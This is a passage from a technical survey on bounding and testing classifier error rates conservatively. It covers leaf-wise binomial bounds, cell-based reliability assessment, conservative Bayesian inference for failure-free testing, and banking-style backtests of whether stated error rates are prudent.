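No classifier can get a smaller bound from a leaf of that size, however few errors it makes. The traffic-sign bound of 0.72% requires at least 956 error-free cases, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 6,900. Splitting 100,000 error-free cases evenly among 50 leaves raises the bound from 0.007% to 0.35%. Adding leaves describes the situation more precisely, but each leaf then has fewer cases to support its bound.

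The stated confidence also applies to each leaf separately, not to the whole tree. If each bound holds with 99.9% confidence and the leaves are independent, all 50 bounds hold together with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, which lowers that probability to 77%. With 95% confidence per leaf, the probability that all 50 bounds hold is only 8%.

The assessor can allow for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability among the leaves. With 256 leaves and 95% overall confidence, the lowest possible bound for 200 cases rises only from 3.4% to 4.2%. The correction does not cover groups that are missing from the calibration data.

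Small groups are the greater difficulty. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an attempt to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 10% for each type of request to a digital assistant. In one dataset, only the largest of eight types, with 167 calibration cases, received this guarantee. The others had 32 to 78 cases, and the study's Hoeffding-based method needs about 120. The exact binomial bound can give the same guarantee with only 22 cases if none are errors, so the choice of bound was part of the obstacle. In a second dataset, the largest type had 16 cases, too few even for the exact bound.

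### Dividing the input space into cells

A group led from the University of Liverpool divides the inputs much more finely. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the classifier will meet in use. If cell i receives a share Opᵢ of the inputs and the classifier mislabels a share λᵢ of those, the overall error rate is

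λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

The fog calculation at the start of this section is the same sum with two cells. Dong and colleagues make their cells smaller than the smallest distance between differently labelled examples, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the observed data into a continuous density, and each λᵢ by drawing random points in the cell and counting how many the classifier mislabels. They then add up the products and use the variances of the estimates to compute an upper bound.

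The random points need no human labels, because each takes the label of its cell. If the labelled data in a cell agree, the cell takes their label. If they conflict, Dong and colleagues cautiously set the cell's error rate to 100%. If a cell is empty, they use the label that the classifier itself gives most often there. This last rule is not conservative, because a classifier that labels every point in an empty cell "green" when the truth is "red" gets an estimated error rate of zero for that cell.

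Results on three artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs suggest that this matters.

| Dataset | Cells | Error rate on test data | Estimated λ | Published 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Dong and colleagues interpret the low estimates as a sign that the classifiers are robust to small changes in the input. But if the data represent the operational profile, as the method assumes, the test error and λ estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. They differ nearly tenfold for the sparse data, where more cells would be empty, and much less for the dense data, so mislabelled empty cells are a likely cause.

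The published bounds also do not follow from the published variances. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, but the published bounds match only if the square root is left out. Either the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations, or the bounds should be about 0.9%, 1.6% and 0.8%. Even the corrected bounds would be far below the test error in the first two cases.

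### Cells for images

Cells multiply quickly with the number of dimensions. Splitting the brightness of each pixel into just two ranges would divide the space of 28 × 28 images into about 10²³⁶ cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compress the data to 8 or 16 dimensions with a neural network, estimate the operational profile there, and examine only a random sample of small regions around existing images. This has several weaknesses:

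- The sample leaves out regions where no one has collected data.
- The bound ignores errors in the estimated profile and in the error rates of individual regions.
- The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a region, although real variation in lighting or viewpoint may follow a different pattern.
- A few heavily weighted regions can dominate the result. On MNIST, the handwritten digits, the variance fluctuated and the bound was loose.

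Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties and describe their solutions as practical compromises.

The method was applied to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Training the detector on deliberately perturbed images lowered its estimated error rate. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that it could make the robot less reliable overall. These comparisons show that the method can help to choose between detectors, but showing that its bounds are conservative would require comparing them with errors counted on independent data collected in use.

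### Leaves and cells compared

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Cell-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases per leaf | Labelled data to assign correct labels to cells, data from use for the profile, and many runs of the classifier |
| Interpretability | High, because leaves have names such as "heavy rain, over 15 metres" | Low for images, because the regions have no simple description |
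| Result | A bound for each situation | One overall figure, built from an estimate for each cell |
| Guarantee | Binomial, if the cases in a leaf are independent and representative | Approximate, and dependent on seven explicit assumptions |

The wrapper is the better basis for a conservative estimate because it counts real errors on labelled cases. Its main weakness is that it can separate only situations that the system measures. If the fog sensor fails, or nobody thought to measure fog, the leaves mix easy and difficult cases again. The cell-based method can detect sensitivity to small changes that a test set might miss, but its extra detail comes from assumptions about cells without data.

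An assessor can also weight the leaf bounds by an operational profile. With the earlier bounds of 0.63% for clear weather and 36% for fog, the overall error rate is at most 1.3% where 2% of images show fog and 4.2% where 10% do. The two leaf bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. If the car moves to a foggier region, the assessor needs a new count of foggy images but no new labels, as long as the classifier's error rate within each kind of weather stays the same.

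## What can be claimed from failure-free operation and prior evidence?

A binomial bound uses only the test results. An assessor often knows more, such as how the developer built and checked the classifier, how similar classifiers performed, or whether a simpler backup system is in place to catch its mistakes. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines this evidence with the test results without requiring a complete prior.

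### Updating a belief about R

Let F be the assessor's prior distribution for R. If R equals x, the probability of n correct labels in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. After such a run, the assessor multiplies the prior weight of each x by this probability and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The confidence that R is at most p is then

P(R ≤ p | n correct labels) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x).

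"Confidence" here means a degree of belief about one classifier, not a success rate over repeated tests as with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence that R ≤ 0.0001 and nothing further. The formula needs a complete distribution, so the assessor might choose one from the beta family to make the arithmetic easy. If the first parameter is set to 1, only one beta distribution puts 90% of its probability at or below 0.0001. That distribution gives R > 0.001 a probability of about one in ten billion, so an assessor who wanted 95% confidence that R ≤ 0.001 would need no tests.

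This near-certainty came from the shape of the curve, and nothing in the evidence justified it. A test with many errors would outweigh the prior, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that after few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on added assumptions such as the curve's shape.

### The worst prior that fits the belief

In CBI, the assessor states only that P(R ≤ ε) = θ, here with ε = 0.0001 and θ = 0.9. The method then uses the prior that satisfies this condition and gives the least posterior confidence that R ≤ p.

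For a failure-free run, a short argument finds it. The weight θ lies at or below ε and supports the claim. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, this weight shrinks most if all of it sits at ε. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, does the most damage just above p. There it contradicts the claim, yet it explains the run of correct labels better than any higher error rate would. The lowest possible confidence is therefore

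c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The same result is simpler as odds:

c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) · ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ.

With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For p = 0.001, each correct label multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so the number of cases needed is

n = ln(19/9)/ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 830.

Without prior evidence, the exact binomial bound requires 2,995 failure-free tests. Most of the reduction in testing comes from the stated prior belief, because the tests only have to double the odds that it is true.

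### How much the answer depends on the belief

| Prior confidence that R ≤ 0.0001 | Failure-free cases needed for 95% confidence that R ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

CBI requires fewer cases than the binomial bound only if the prior confidence exceeds about 56%. The same pattern holds for far stricter targets. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles. CBI requires 69 million given 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if that prior confidence is only 10%.

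The target ε affects the number of cases required mainly when it is close to the claim. If the assessor were 90% confident that the classifier never fails (ε = 0), the requirement would fall only from 830 cases to 747. With ε = 0.0009, it would rise to about 7,500. No amount of testing supports a claim below ε. An assessor who has stated a belief only about R ≤ 0.0001 cannot reach any confidence in R ≤ 0.00005, because all the probability assigned to R ≤ 0.0001 might lie at 0.0001 itself.

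A classifier with a true error rate just above 0.001 has a 44% chance of passing a test of 830 cases without an error, and a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-case test. The shorter test is reasonable if such classifiers rarely reach it, as the 90% prior belief implies, but it gives little protection if that belief is wrong.

### Errors during the test

If the classifier makes k errors in n cases, the probability of the data becomes proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is zero at x = 0. An assessor who allows that R might be zero has to consider the prior that puts all the favourable weight there. A single error then eliminates that weight, and the guaranteed confidence drops permanently to zero. The method therefore also needs a lower limit on R. For cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, on the grounds that even perfect software cannot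 prevent every burst tyre.

In the running example, suppose the assessor is certain that R is at least two in a billion. One error then raises the number of cases CBI requires from 830 to about 13,900, while the number required by the binomial bound rises only from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the lower limit is one in a million instead, CBI requires about 7,700 cases. After an error, the favourable case under the worst prior is a classifier so good that an error was almost impossible, so the error is strong evidence against that case.

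The difference grows with the number of errors. With 43 recorded deaths and a target 20% below the human rate, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles of testing, while CBI requires 79 billion even with 90% prior confidence. Prior evidence reduces the testing required mainly when no errors occur.

### When the records omit the type of error

So far R has been a single unknown. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad split it into P, the probability that the next decision is a false positive, and Q, the probability that it is a false negative, so that R = P + Q. In their example, which is again the monitor on a self-driving car, a false positive blocks a safe manoeuvre and a false negative allows a dangerous one.

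Recording the type of each failure takes work. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the car's later data usually show whether it was safe. If the monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next, and a car that brakes and stays safe may not have needed to brake. Analysts then have to reconstruct from the logged data what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on their simulation. An operator may therefore have a reliable count of failures but no breakdown by type.

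Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of two conditions: whether the assessor knows the types of the errors, and whether the assessor can defend a lower limit only for R or for P and Q separately. All four have the same form:

c = θ · L_fit / [θ · L_fit + (1 − θ) · L_unfit].

L_fit is the lowest probability of the observed results under any permitted pair (P, Q) that meets the engineering target. L_unfit is the highest probability under any pair that violates the claim. If the observed results contain no errors, both depend only on P + Q, and the four theorems give the same confidence.

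In the paper's scenario, the assessor has 90% prior confidence that R is no higher than a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in a slightly higher limit. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough to support a limit less than 1% above the target, and then makes one error.

| Theorem | Type of error known? | Lower limit on | Further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence |
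|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | R | About 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | No | P and Q separately | About 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | Yes | R | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | P and Q separately | About 10¹³ |

In Theorem 3, the lower limit on R still allows P to be zero, so under the worst-case prior, a monitor that meets the target never makes false positives. If the error was a false positive, it rules out that monitor. All the remaining belief is then on monitors that violate the claim, and further success cannot change this. The same happens with a false negative if Q can be zero.

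Theorem 4 excludes zero by requiring P and Q to be at least 10⁻¹⁵. A false positive is then about 100,000 times as probable for the worst unfit monitor, with P near 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, as for a fit one with P = 10⁻¹⁵. A long run of correct decisions can outweigh that factor. In Theorems 1 and 2, the assessor knows only that some error occurred. An error is less than 1% more probable at the claimed limit than at the target, so observing one reduces confidence only slightly.

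An assessor who has only the total can therefore apply a worst-case method correctly and still reach a conclusion that the full records would not support. For any single prior, the confidence based on the total is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible breakdown, so at least one breakdown gives a confidence no higher than that average. To address this, Salako and Muhammad compute the worst case for every breakdown and report the lowest. For two errors, the possible breakdowns are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. If the assessor can defend only a lower limit on R, the result is zero.

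The thousandfold gap between Theorem 4 and the first two theorems arises because the claim is close to the target. For the more modest claim of R ≤ 0.001, with 90% prior confidence in R ≤ 0.0001 and lower limits of one in a billion on P and Q, the same formulas give about 13,900 cases after one error of unknown type and 16,200 after one of known type. Not knowing the error's type therefore makes little difference here, provided the assessor can defend both lower limits.

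### When outcomes depend on one another

All these calculations treat the outcomes as independent. Salako and Muhammad also analysed a model in which the probability of each outcome can depend on the previous one, and the assessor states how confident they are that the outcomes are independent. They computed the guaranteed confidence in the claim R ≤ 0.01 after failure-free runs of increasing length. This confidence kept rising if the assessor was certain of independence, but with any doubt it rose at first and eventually fell towards zero.

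A simpler model in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, makes the reason visible. Let φ be the prior probability that outcomes cluster, so that successes tend to follow successes. In the extreme case, a run that starts well never ends. A classifier with an error rate just above p then completes any number of cases without an error with probability 1 − p. If the assessor gives no weight to the opposite pattern, in which errors and successes tend to alternate, the guaranteed confidence is

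c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)].

The last term does not shrink as n grows, but the favourable term does. Even a classifier with an error rate of 0.0001 has only a 37% chance of 10,000 independent successes in a row, and a 0.7% chance of 50,000. With φ = 1% and the other numbers as before, the formula gives these results:

| Failure-free cases | Guaranteed confidence that R ≤ 0.001 |
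|---|---|
| 830 | 94.4% |
| 4,500 | 98.1% |
| 15,600 | 95.0% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

This behaviour is sensible, although it looks paradoxical, because a run with implausibly few errors for the classifier's expected error rate may mean that the test cases were unusually easy or that the procedure for checking labels missed errors. More cases from the same source can't settle this, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as cases from new journeys or an independent check of the labels.

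A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on a system's failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certain to be independent, the 99% bound on its failure rate is 0.0047%. A 0.35% prior probability of clustering raises the bound to 10%.

Two circumstances prevent the decline. One is that the assessor has real grounds to believe the system may be perfect, in which case ε is zero and the favourable term no longer shrinks. With 90% confidence in perfection and a 1% doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence levels off at 98.9%. Salako and Zhao apply this to simple reactor protection software and consider it unrealistic for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning.

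A few errors can also help, because an error followed by successes rules out the most extreme form of clustering, in which the same outcome repeats forever. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more cases, and not if the prior belief is too weak. For example, if the errors are isolated and the assessor considers clustering at least as probable as meeting the target, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however long testing continues.

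### Where the prior confidence comes from

Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue that in CBI the stated conditions represent the assessor's beliefs, and the worst prior is only the most critical reading that those conditions allow. They are replying to the most obvious objection to CBI, which is that nobody holds the priors it uses. It would be absurd, for example, to believe that a classifier's R is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001, with nothing in between. As the assessor adds conditions, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

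The reply is convincing, because an assessor who finds the worst prior absurd can say what evidence excludes it. If the assessor can defend 94% confidence that R ≤ 0.001 in addition to 90% confidence that R ≤ 0.0001, the number of failure-free cases required falls from 830 to 223. If no evidence supports the extra condition, the requirement remains 830.

The objection that the stated beliefs lack support is harder to answer. Demonstrating R ≤ 0.0001 with 90% confidence from tests alone would take about 23,000 cases without an error, far more than the 2,995 that would establish the final claim directly. The prior confidence must therefore come from another kind of evidence, separate from the test data, so that the assessor does not count the same successes twice.

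*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests checking what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar verification later proved free of safety faults. It considers architectures most promising when a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, which supports a strong belief about the safety of the whole car but not about its classifier's error rate.

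Salako and Muhammad recommend obtaining the judgement through formal elicitation, in which an interviewer describes possible successes and failures and asks experts how much each would surprise them, given the evidence about the development process. American nuclear risk assessments used this method where data were scarce. It is meant to make the judgement transparent and repeatable, though experts may still defend different values. For the lower limits, Salako and Muhammad point to the record of similar classifiers, such as a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted. That record makes a limit above zero plausible, but it gives little reason to choose 10⁻¹⁵ over 10⁻¹². In the scenario with one known false positive, the choice between those two limits is the difference between needing about 14 trillion further decisions and needing about 6 trillion.

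*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* calls elicitation an open problem and recommends repeating the calculation over a range of beliefs. If the conclusion holds across the range, the exact value doesn't matter. In the running example, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the number of cases needed, so an assessor who can defend only "somewhere between 80% and 90%" should plan for 1,731 cases.

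### What the guarantee is conditional on

CBI's guarantee depends on the stated beliefs, the statistical model, the observations and the claim. The beliefs include the lower limits, which the assessor treats as certain. The basic model assumes independent outcomes, an unchanged classifier and stable conditions of use. The counts must be correct and include all the relevant detail the assessor has. Salako and Muhammad do not model uncertainty about whether each decision was right. For a different claim, such as one about the expected value of R, the assessor has to find the worst prior again.

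A result can be conservative under one model and optimistic under a more detailed one. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises CBI on these grounds when it assumes a single unknown accident rate even though roads and weather vary. Popov instead treats the accident rate in each driving condition, and the share of miles in each, as separate unknowns. In some of the paper's constructed examples, accident-free driving makes the assessor more pessimistic.

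Accident-free driving can raise the estimated accident rate if it suggests that dangerous conditions are more common than expected. Suppose an assessor expects one accident per million miles in clear weather and 100 per million in fog, with fog on 2% of miles. The overall rate is then about 3 per million. If 1,000 accident-free miles include 100 in fog, they provide little evidence about the accident rate in fog but suggest that fog is far more common than expected. With fog on 10% of miles, the overall rate would be about 11 per million. A model with one unknown would miss this increase because it would count only 1,000 successes.

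Salako and Muhammad accept the criticism and answer that CBI would have been conservative in Popov's comparison if it had included the driving conditions. They are right, but the assessor must still decide which details to include and cannot use the theorems to detect an omission. The assessor can at least repeat the analysis with a more detailed model, as Salako and Muhammad did for error types and for dependence, and report the lower confidence if the results differ.

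## How can one test whether an estimate is conservative?

Suppose a developer states that a classifier's error rate is 1%. An assessor tests the classifier on 2,000 labelled cases that the developer did not use to obtain the estimate, and counts 26 errors, a rate of 1.3%. The gap δ is negative, but chance alone often produces a negative gap. Whether the result counts against the developer depends on whether the developer must show that the estimate is conservative or the assessor must show that it is not.

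### The burden of proof

The assessor can presume that the estimate is conservative and look for evidence that R exceeds α̂. The p-value of this refutation test is the probability of counting at least as many errors if R were exactly the stated rate:

P(K ≥ 26 | n = 2,000, R = 0.01) ≈ 0.11.

A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would make 26 or more errors in about one test out of nine, so 26 errors do not refute the estimate. Refuting it at the usual 5% level would take at least 29.

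Alternatively, the assessor can presume that the estimate is too low and demand evidence that R lies below it. The p-value of this confirmation test is the probability of counting no more errors than were observed if R = 1%. It is 0.038 for 12 errors and 0.065 for 13, so confirmation at the 5% level requires 12 errors or fewer. This is the same as requiring the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound to lie below 1%. The bound is 0.97% for 12 errors and 1.03% for 13.

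Any count from 13 to 28 neither refutes nor confirms the estimate. If there are 26 errors, a developer can truthfully report that the estimate "passed" a statistical test, although the evidence is mildly against it.

Banks face the same problem. They state a probability of default for each group of borrowers and later count the defaults, which correspond to a classifier's errors. European supervisors test the presumption that the stated probability is high enough. Tasche (2020), in *Proving prediction prudence*, describes passing such a test as an "acquittal" for lack of evidence, and argues for also testing the opposite presumption, that the probability is too low. International rules require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of that margin.

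The presumption matters most when the test is small. With 100 cases and a stated rate of 1%, it takes at least four errors to refute the claim, and a classifier with a true rate of 2% makes four or more only 14% of the time. A developer who only has to avoid refutation therefore benefits from testing as little as possible. Confirming the claim takes at least 299 cases, even if the classifier makes no errors. Requiring confirmation is the better default for a safety claim, because a lack of data then counts against the claim.

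### Power and sample size

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the power of both tests at the 5% significance level, for a stated rate of 1% and 2,000 cases. The last column shows roughly how many cases would raise the power to 80%.

| True rate | Chance of refuting the estimate | Chance of confirming it | Cases needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | almost 0% | 79% | 2,000 |
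| 0.8% | 0.2% | 19% | 14,200 |
| 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% | – |
| 1.2% | 18% | 0.5% | 16,300 |
| 1.5% | 60% | under 0.1% | 2,800 |
| 2.0% | 97% | almost 0% | 800 |

The sample sizes come from a normal approximation that works in both directions:

n ≈ [(1.645 · √(α̂(1 − α̂)) + 0.84 · √(R(1 − R)))/(R − α̂)]².

The constants correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The difference R − α̂ is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases. An estimate that is only slightly conservative therefore takes many cases to confirm, about 59,000 if the true rate is 0.9%.

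Analysing the same count differently would not help, because for a single group the one-sided binomial test is the most powerful non-randomised test at its level (Coppens, Mayer and colleagues, 2016, *Advances in multivariate back-testing for credit risk underestimation*).

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they refute estimates over differences too small to matter. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stated default rate of 0.83% and an observed rate of 0.92%. The estimate passes with 500 or 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000. An assessor can avoid this by fixing a tolerance in advance and testing against α̂ plus the tolerance. Casellina and colleagues instead compute the lowest stated rate that would have passed, and then how much more capital the bank would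 need at that rate. For a classifier, the equivalent of the extra capital is the number of extra errors per year.

### Estimates built from individual risks

Many methods give each input its own estimated risk uᵢ, and α̂ is the average. Let eᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the risks are correct and the errors independent, the number of errors has mean Σuᵢ and variance Σuᵢ(1 − uᵢ), so

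Z = Σ(eᵢ − uᵢ)/√(Σuᵢ(1 − uᵢ))

has approximately a standard normal distribution. The assessor reads it one-sided. A value above 1.645 refutes the estimate at the 5% level, and a value below −1.645 confirms it.

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 cases have a stated risk of 0.4% and the other 500 a stated risk of 2.8%. The expected number of errors is again 20, and the standard deviation is 4.43. For 26 errors, Z is 1.36 and the p-value is 0.09, or 0.11 after the usual half-error correction for whole-number counts. If instead 1,000 of the cases had the higher risk, the expected number would be 32, and the same 26 errors would give Z = −1.07. The per-case test allows for the mix of cases, whereas a test against a flat 1% would count the extra errors from a harder mix as evidence against the estimate. When the expected number of errors is small, the normal approximation is poor, and the assessor should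 compute the distribution of the count exactly, which Tasche notes is easy to do.

The variance in the formula is right only if the individual risks are right, not just their average. Suppose half the cases have a stated risk of 5% and half 45%, but the true risk is 25% for every case. The average is correct, yet the formula understates the variance, and the test refutes the estimate 7% of the time instead of 5%. Tasche uses a larger variance, which adds the uncertainty about which cases are in the sample. This makes both false and correct refutations rarer. In the flat 1% example, the added uncertainty doubles the variance and raises the p-value for 26 errors to about 0.20.

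A better-known test, devised by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, checks whether the Brier score is as high as it should be if the risks are correct. Since eᵢ is either 0 or 1,

(eᵢ − uᵢ)² − uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) = (eᵢ − uᵢ)(1 − 2uᵢ),

so Spiegelhalter's statistic is the same sum with a weight on each case:

Z_S = Σ(eᵢ − uᵢ)(1 − 2uᵢ)/√(Σ(1 − 2uᵢ)² · uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)).

If all the risks are small, the weights are close to 1 and the two statistics nearly agree. A case with a risk of 50% has zero weight, and above 50% the weight is negative. A classifier with many categories may well choose a label that it gives a probability of only 30%. If such labels are wrong 80% of the time instead of the stated 70%, the estimate is too low, but Z_S goes down. Analysts usually apply Spiegelhalter's test in both directions, as a general check of calibration. For a test of conservatism, the unweighted sum is safer because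 its sign always has the same meaning.

An assessor can also weight cases by the loss an error would cause, using the statistic Σwᵢ(eᵢ − uᵢ)/√(Σwᵢ²uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)). Tasche recommends running both the weighted and unweighted tests, calling the estimates prudent only if both tests confirm it, and raising an alarm if either refutes it.

In Tasche's example, which compares predicted and actual loss rates on 100 defaulted loans, the result depends on how the loans are weighted. When they were weighted by size, actual losses were 9.8 percentage points below the predictions, and the p-value for confirming that the predictions were conservative was 0.016. With equal weights, actual losses were 2.1 points above the predictions, and the p-value was 0.67. Two loans made up 16% of the total weight when weighted by size, so the favourable result depended a good deal on a few large loans.

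### Classes and subgroups

When an overstatement in one group cancels an understatement in another, none of these sums detects the understatement. The assessor can test each class or subgroup separately, but running more tests raises the chance of a false refutation. Coppens and colleagues calculate that with seven groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false refutation is 30%.

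The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of groups. It works whether or not the groups are independent, but it can be needlessly strict when some groups are small. Suppose a large group has a p-value of 0.012, and the assessor also tests five groups of 50 cases, each with a stated rate of 1%. Bonferroni multiplies 0.012 by six, which gives 0.072, and the refutation fails. But a group of 50 can hardly produce so low a p-value by chance. Three errors give 0.0138, which is not low enough, and four or more occur with a probability of only 0.0016. The "min-P" method, which euro-area central banks use to validate their own credit ratings, takes this into account. It computes the chance that any of the six p-values would be 0.012 or lower:

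1 − (1 − 0.012) · (1 − 0.0016)⁵ ≈ 0.020.

The refutation now stands. In this simple form the calculation assumes that the groups are independent.

Tests on small groups still have little power. If the 2,000 cases are split into ten groups of 200, each with a stated error rate of 1%, refuting the estimate for one group requires at least seven errors after correction for multiple testing. A group with a true rate of 3% would have that many errors only 39% of the time.

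Separate tests can also miss a small understatement that all the groups share. If each of the ten groups has three errors, every p-value is 0.32 before correction, but the pooled count of 30 errors in 2,000 cases has a p-value of 0.021. Coppens and colleagues therefore developed tests that assess all groups jointly and reject the estimate when the counts are moderately high in every group. These tests had more power than min-P in most scenarios studied, but they take much longer to compute. A simpler option is to add a test of the pooled count and correct for one more test.

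To claim that the estimate is conservative in every group, the assessor has to confirm it in each one, but no correction for multiple tests is necessary. If the estimate is too low in even one group, the assessor will make the false claim only if that group's test wrongly confirms the estimate, which happens at most 5% of the time. A group of 200 cases is too small to confirm a rate of 1%, because a classifier with exactly that rate has a 13% chance of making no errors, which is above the 5% limit. The assessor can state a higher rate for the small groups or collect more cases from them.

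### The Jeffreys test in banking

Banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) report a refutation test as a matter of routine. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out the calculation. If D of the N customers in a rating grade default within the year, the p-value is

p = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½),

where PD is the stated probability of default and F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. The bank computes this for every grade and once for the whole portfolio. The stated probability is the final one, after the bank has added any margin of conservatism.

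The formula is Bayesian. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown probability, and p is the resulting probability that the true default rate is below the stated one. For 26 errors in 2,000 cases and a stated rate of 1%, p is about 0.09. The description of the test sets no pass mark, but GARP, a professional association of risk managers, describes a traffic-light scale: red below 5%, orange from 5% to 10%, and green above 10%. On this scale, 28 errors are red, 26 are orange, and 25 are green, even though with 25 errors the probability that the estimate is conservative is only 13%. An assessor who wanted to use the same formula to confirm that the estimate is conservative would ask for a p-value above 95%, which again requires 12 errors or fewer.

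The Jeffreys test and the exact binomial test differ noticeably only when there are few errors. In an example from GARP, one loan defaults out of 250 with a stated default probability of 1%. The Jeffreys p-value is about 0.83, and the exact binomial p-value is 0.92.

The ECB still requires significant banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models (*Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form*, 2024). Folpmers (2020), in *Probability of Default*, objects that the test gives banks an incentive to overestimate, since only an estimate that is too low can fail. A supervisor concerned with safety wants some overestimation, but the test needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

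The binomial test's more serious weakness is that it assumes defaults are independent. In a recession many borrowers default together, so a correct estimate can fail the test badly in one year. Casellina and colleagues applied the ordinary one-sided version to 2,250 yearly results for rating grades at 45 European banks, covering loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. Stated default probabilities were about 1.5 times the observed rates on average, yet the test flagged grades containing 16.7% of the lending. Correcting for defaults that cluster within a year and from one year to the next reduced that figure to about 3%.

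The correction raises the number of defaults needed to refute an estimate. For 200 borrowers with a stated default probability of 5%, the 95% limit is 15 defaults if borrowers default independently. The limit rises to 20 if borrowers are moderately correlated, and to 27 if bad years also tend to follow bad years. The assessor has to choose these correlations, and assuming high ones makes it hard to refute an estimate that is too low.

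For a classifier, images cluster in a similar way when they come from the same journey or patient. Suppose the 2,000 cases come in groups of 20 and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the error count then rises from 4.4 to 7.6. Refuting the estimate takes about 33 errors instead of 29, and confirming it takes about 7 or fewer instead of 12 or fewer. Ignoring the correlation therefore makes a refutation test too harsh on the developer and a confirmation test too lenient.

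### Checking a method

A passed test supports one estimate for one classifier. To find out whether a method produces conservative estimates in general, a researcher can simulate assessments in which R is known:

1. Choose a value of R and a way of generating cases.
2. Draw a set of labelled cases of the size an assessor would have.
3. Apply the whole method, including any choice of threshold or model, and record its estimate or bound.
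4. Repeat many times and count how often the result is below R.

For a 95% bound, the share of shortfalls should be at most 5%. The researcher should try several values of R, because a formula that works at 10% can fail badly at 0.1%, as the normal approximation does. The simulations should also include conditions that might make the method fail. Casellina and colleagues, for example, simulated portfolios of 500 to 10,000 borrowers with and without the two kinds of correlation, a million times for each combination.

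In a calculation with their model, the ordinary binomial test at the 5% level rejects a correct estimate about 37% of the time when a portfolio has 10,000 borrowers, a true default probability of 5%, and a correlation of 5% between borrowers. A simulation that omitted this correlation and treated defaults as independent would have shown the expected rejection rate of 5%.

The number of shortfalls varies by chance. Zhou and Wang checked their code for the betting bound with 200 simulated tests and found that the bound covered the true rate in at least 94.5% of them, so it fell short in at most 11. The exact 95% interval for 11 in 200 runs from about 3% to 10%, so 200 tests can reveal a large error but can't distinguish a shortfall rate of 5% from one of 9%. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error falls to 0.2 percentage points. Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers report such intervals.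 The exact bound missed its target on unfamiliar groups in 27% of trials, and the interval for that rate is 19% to 37%, well above the permitted 10%.

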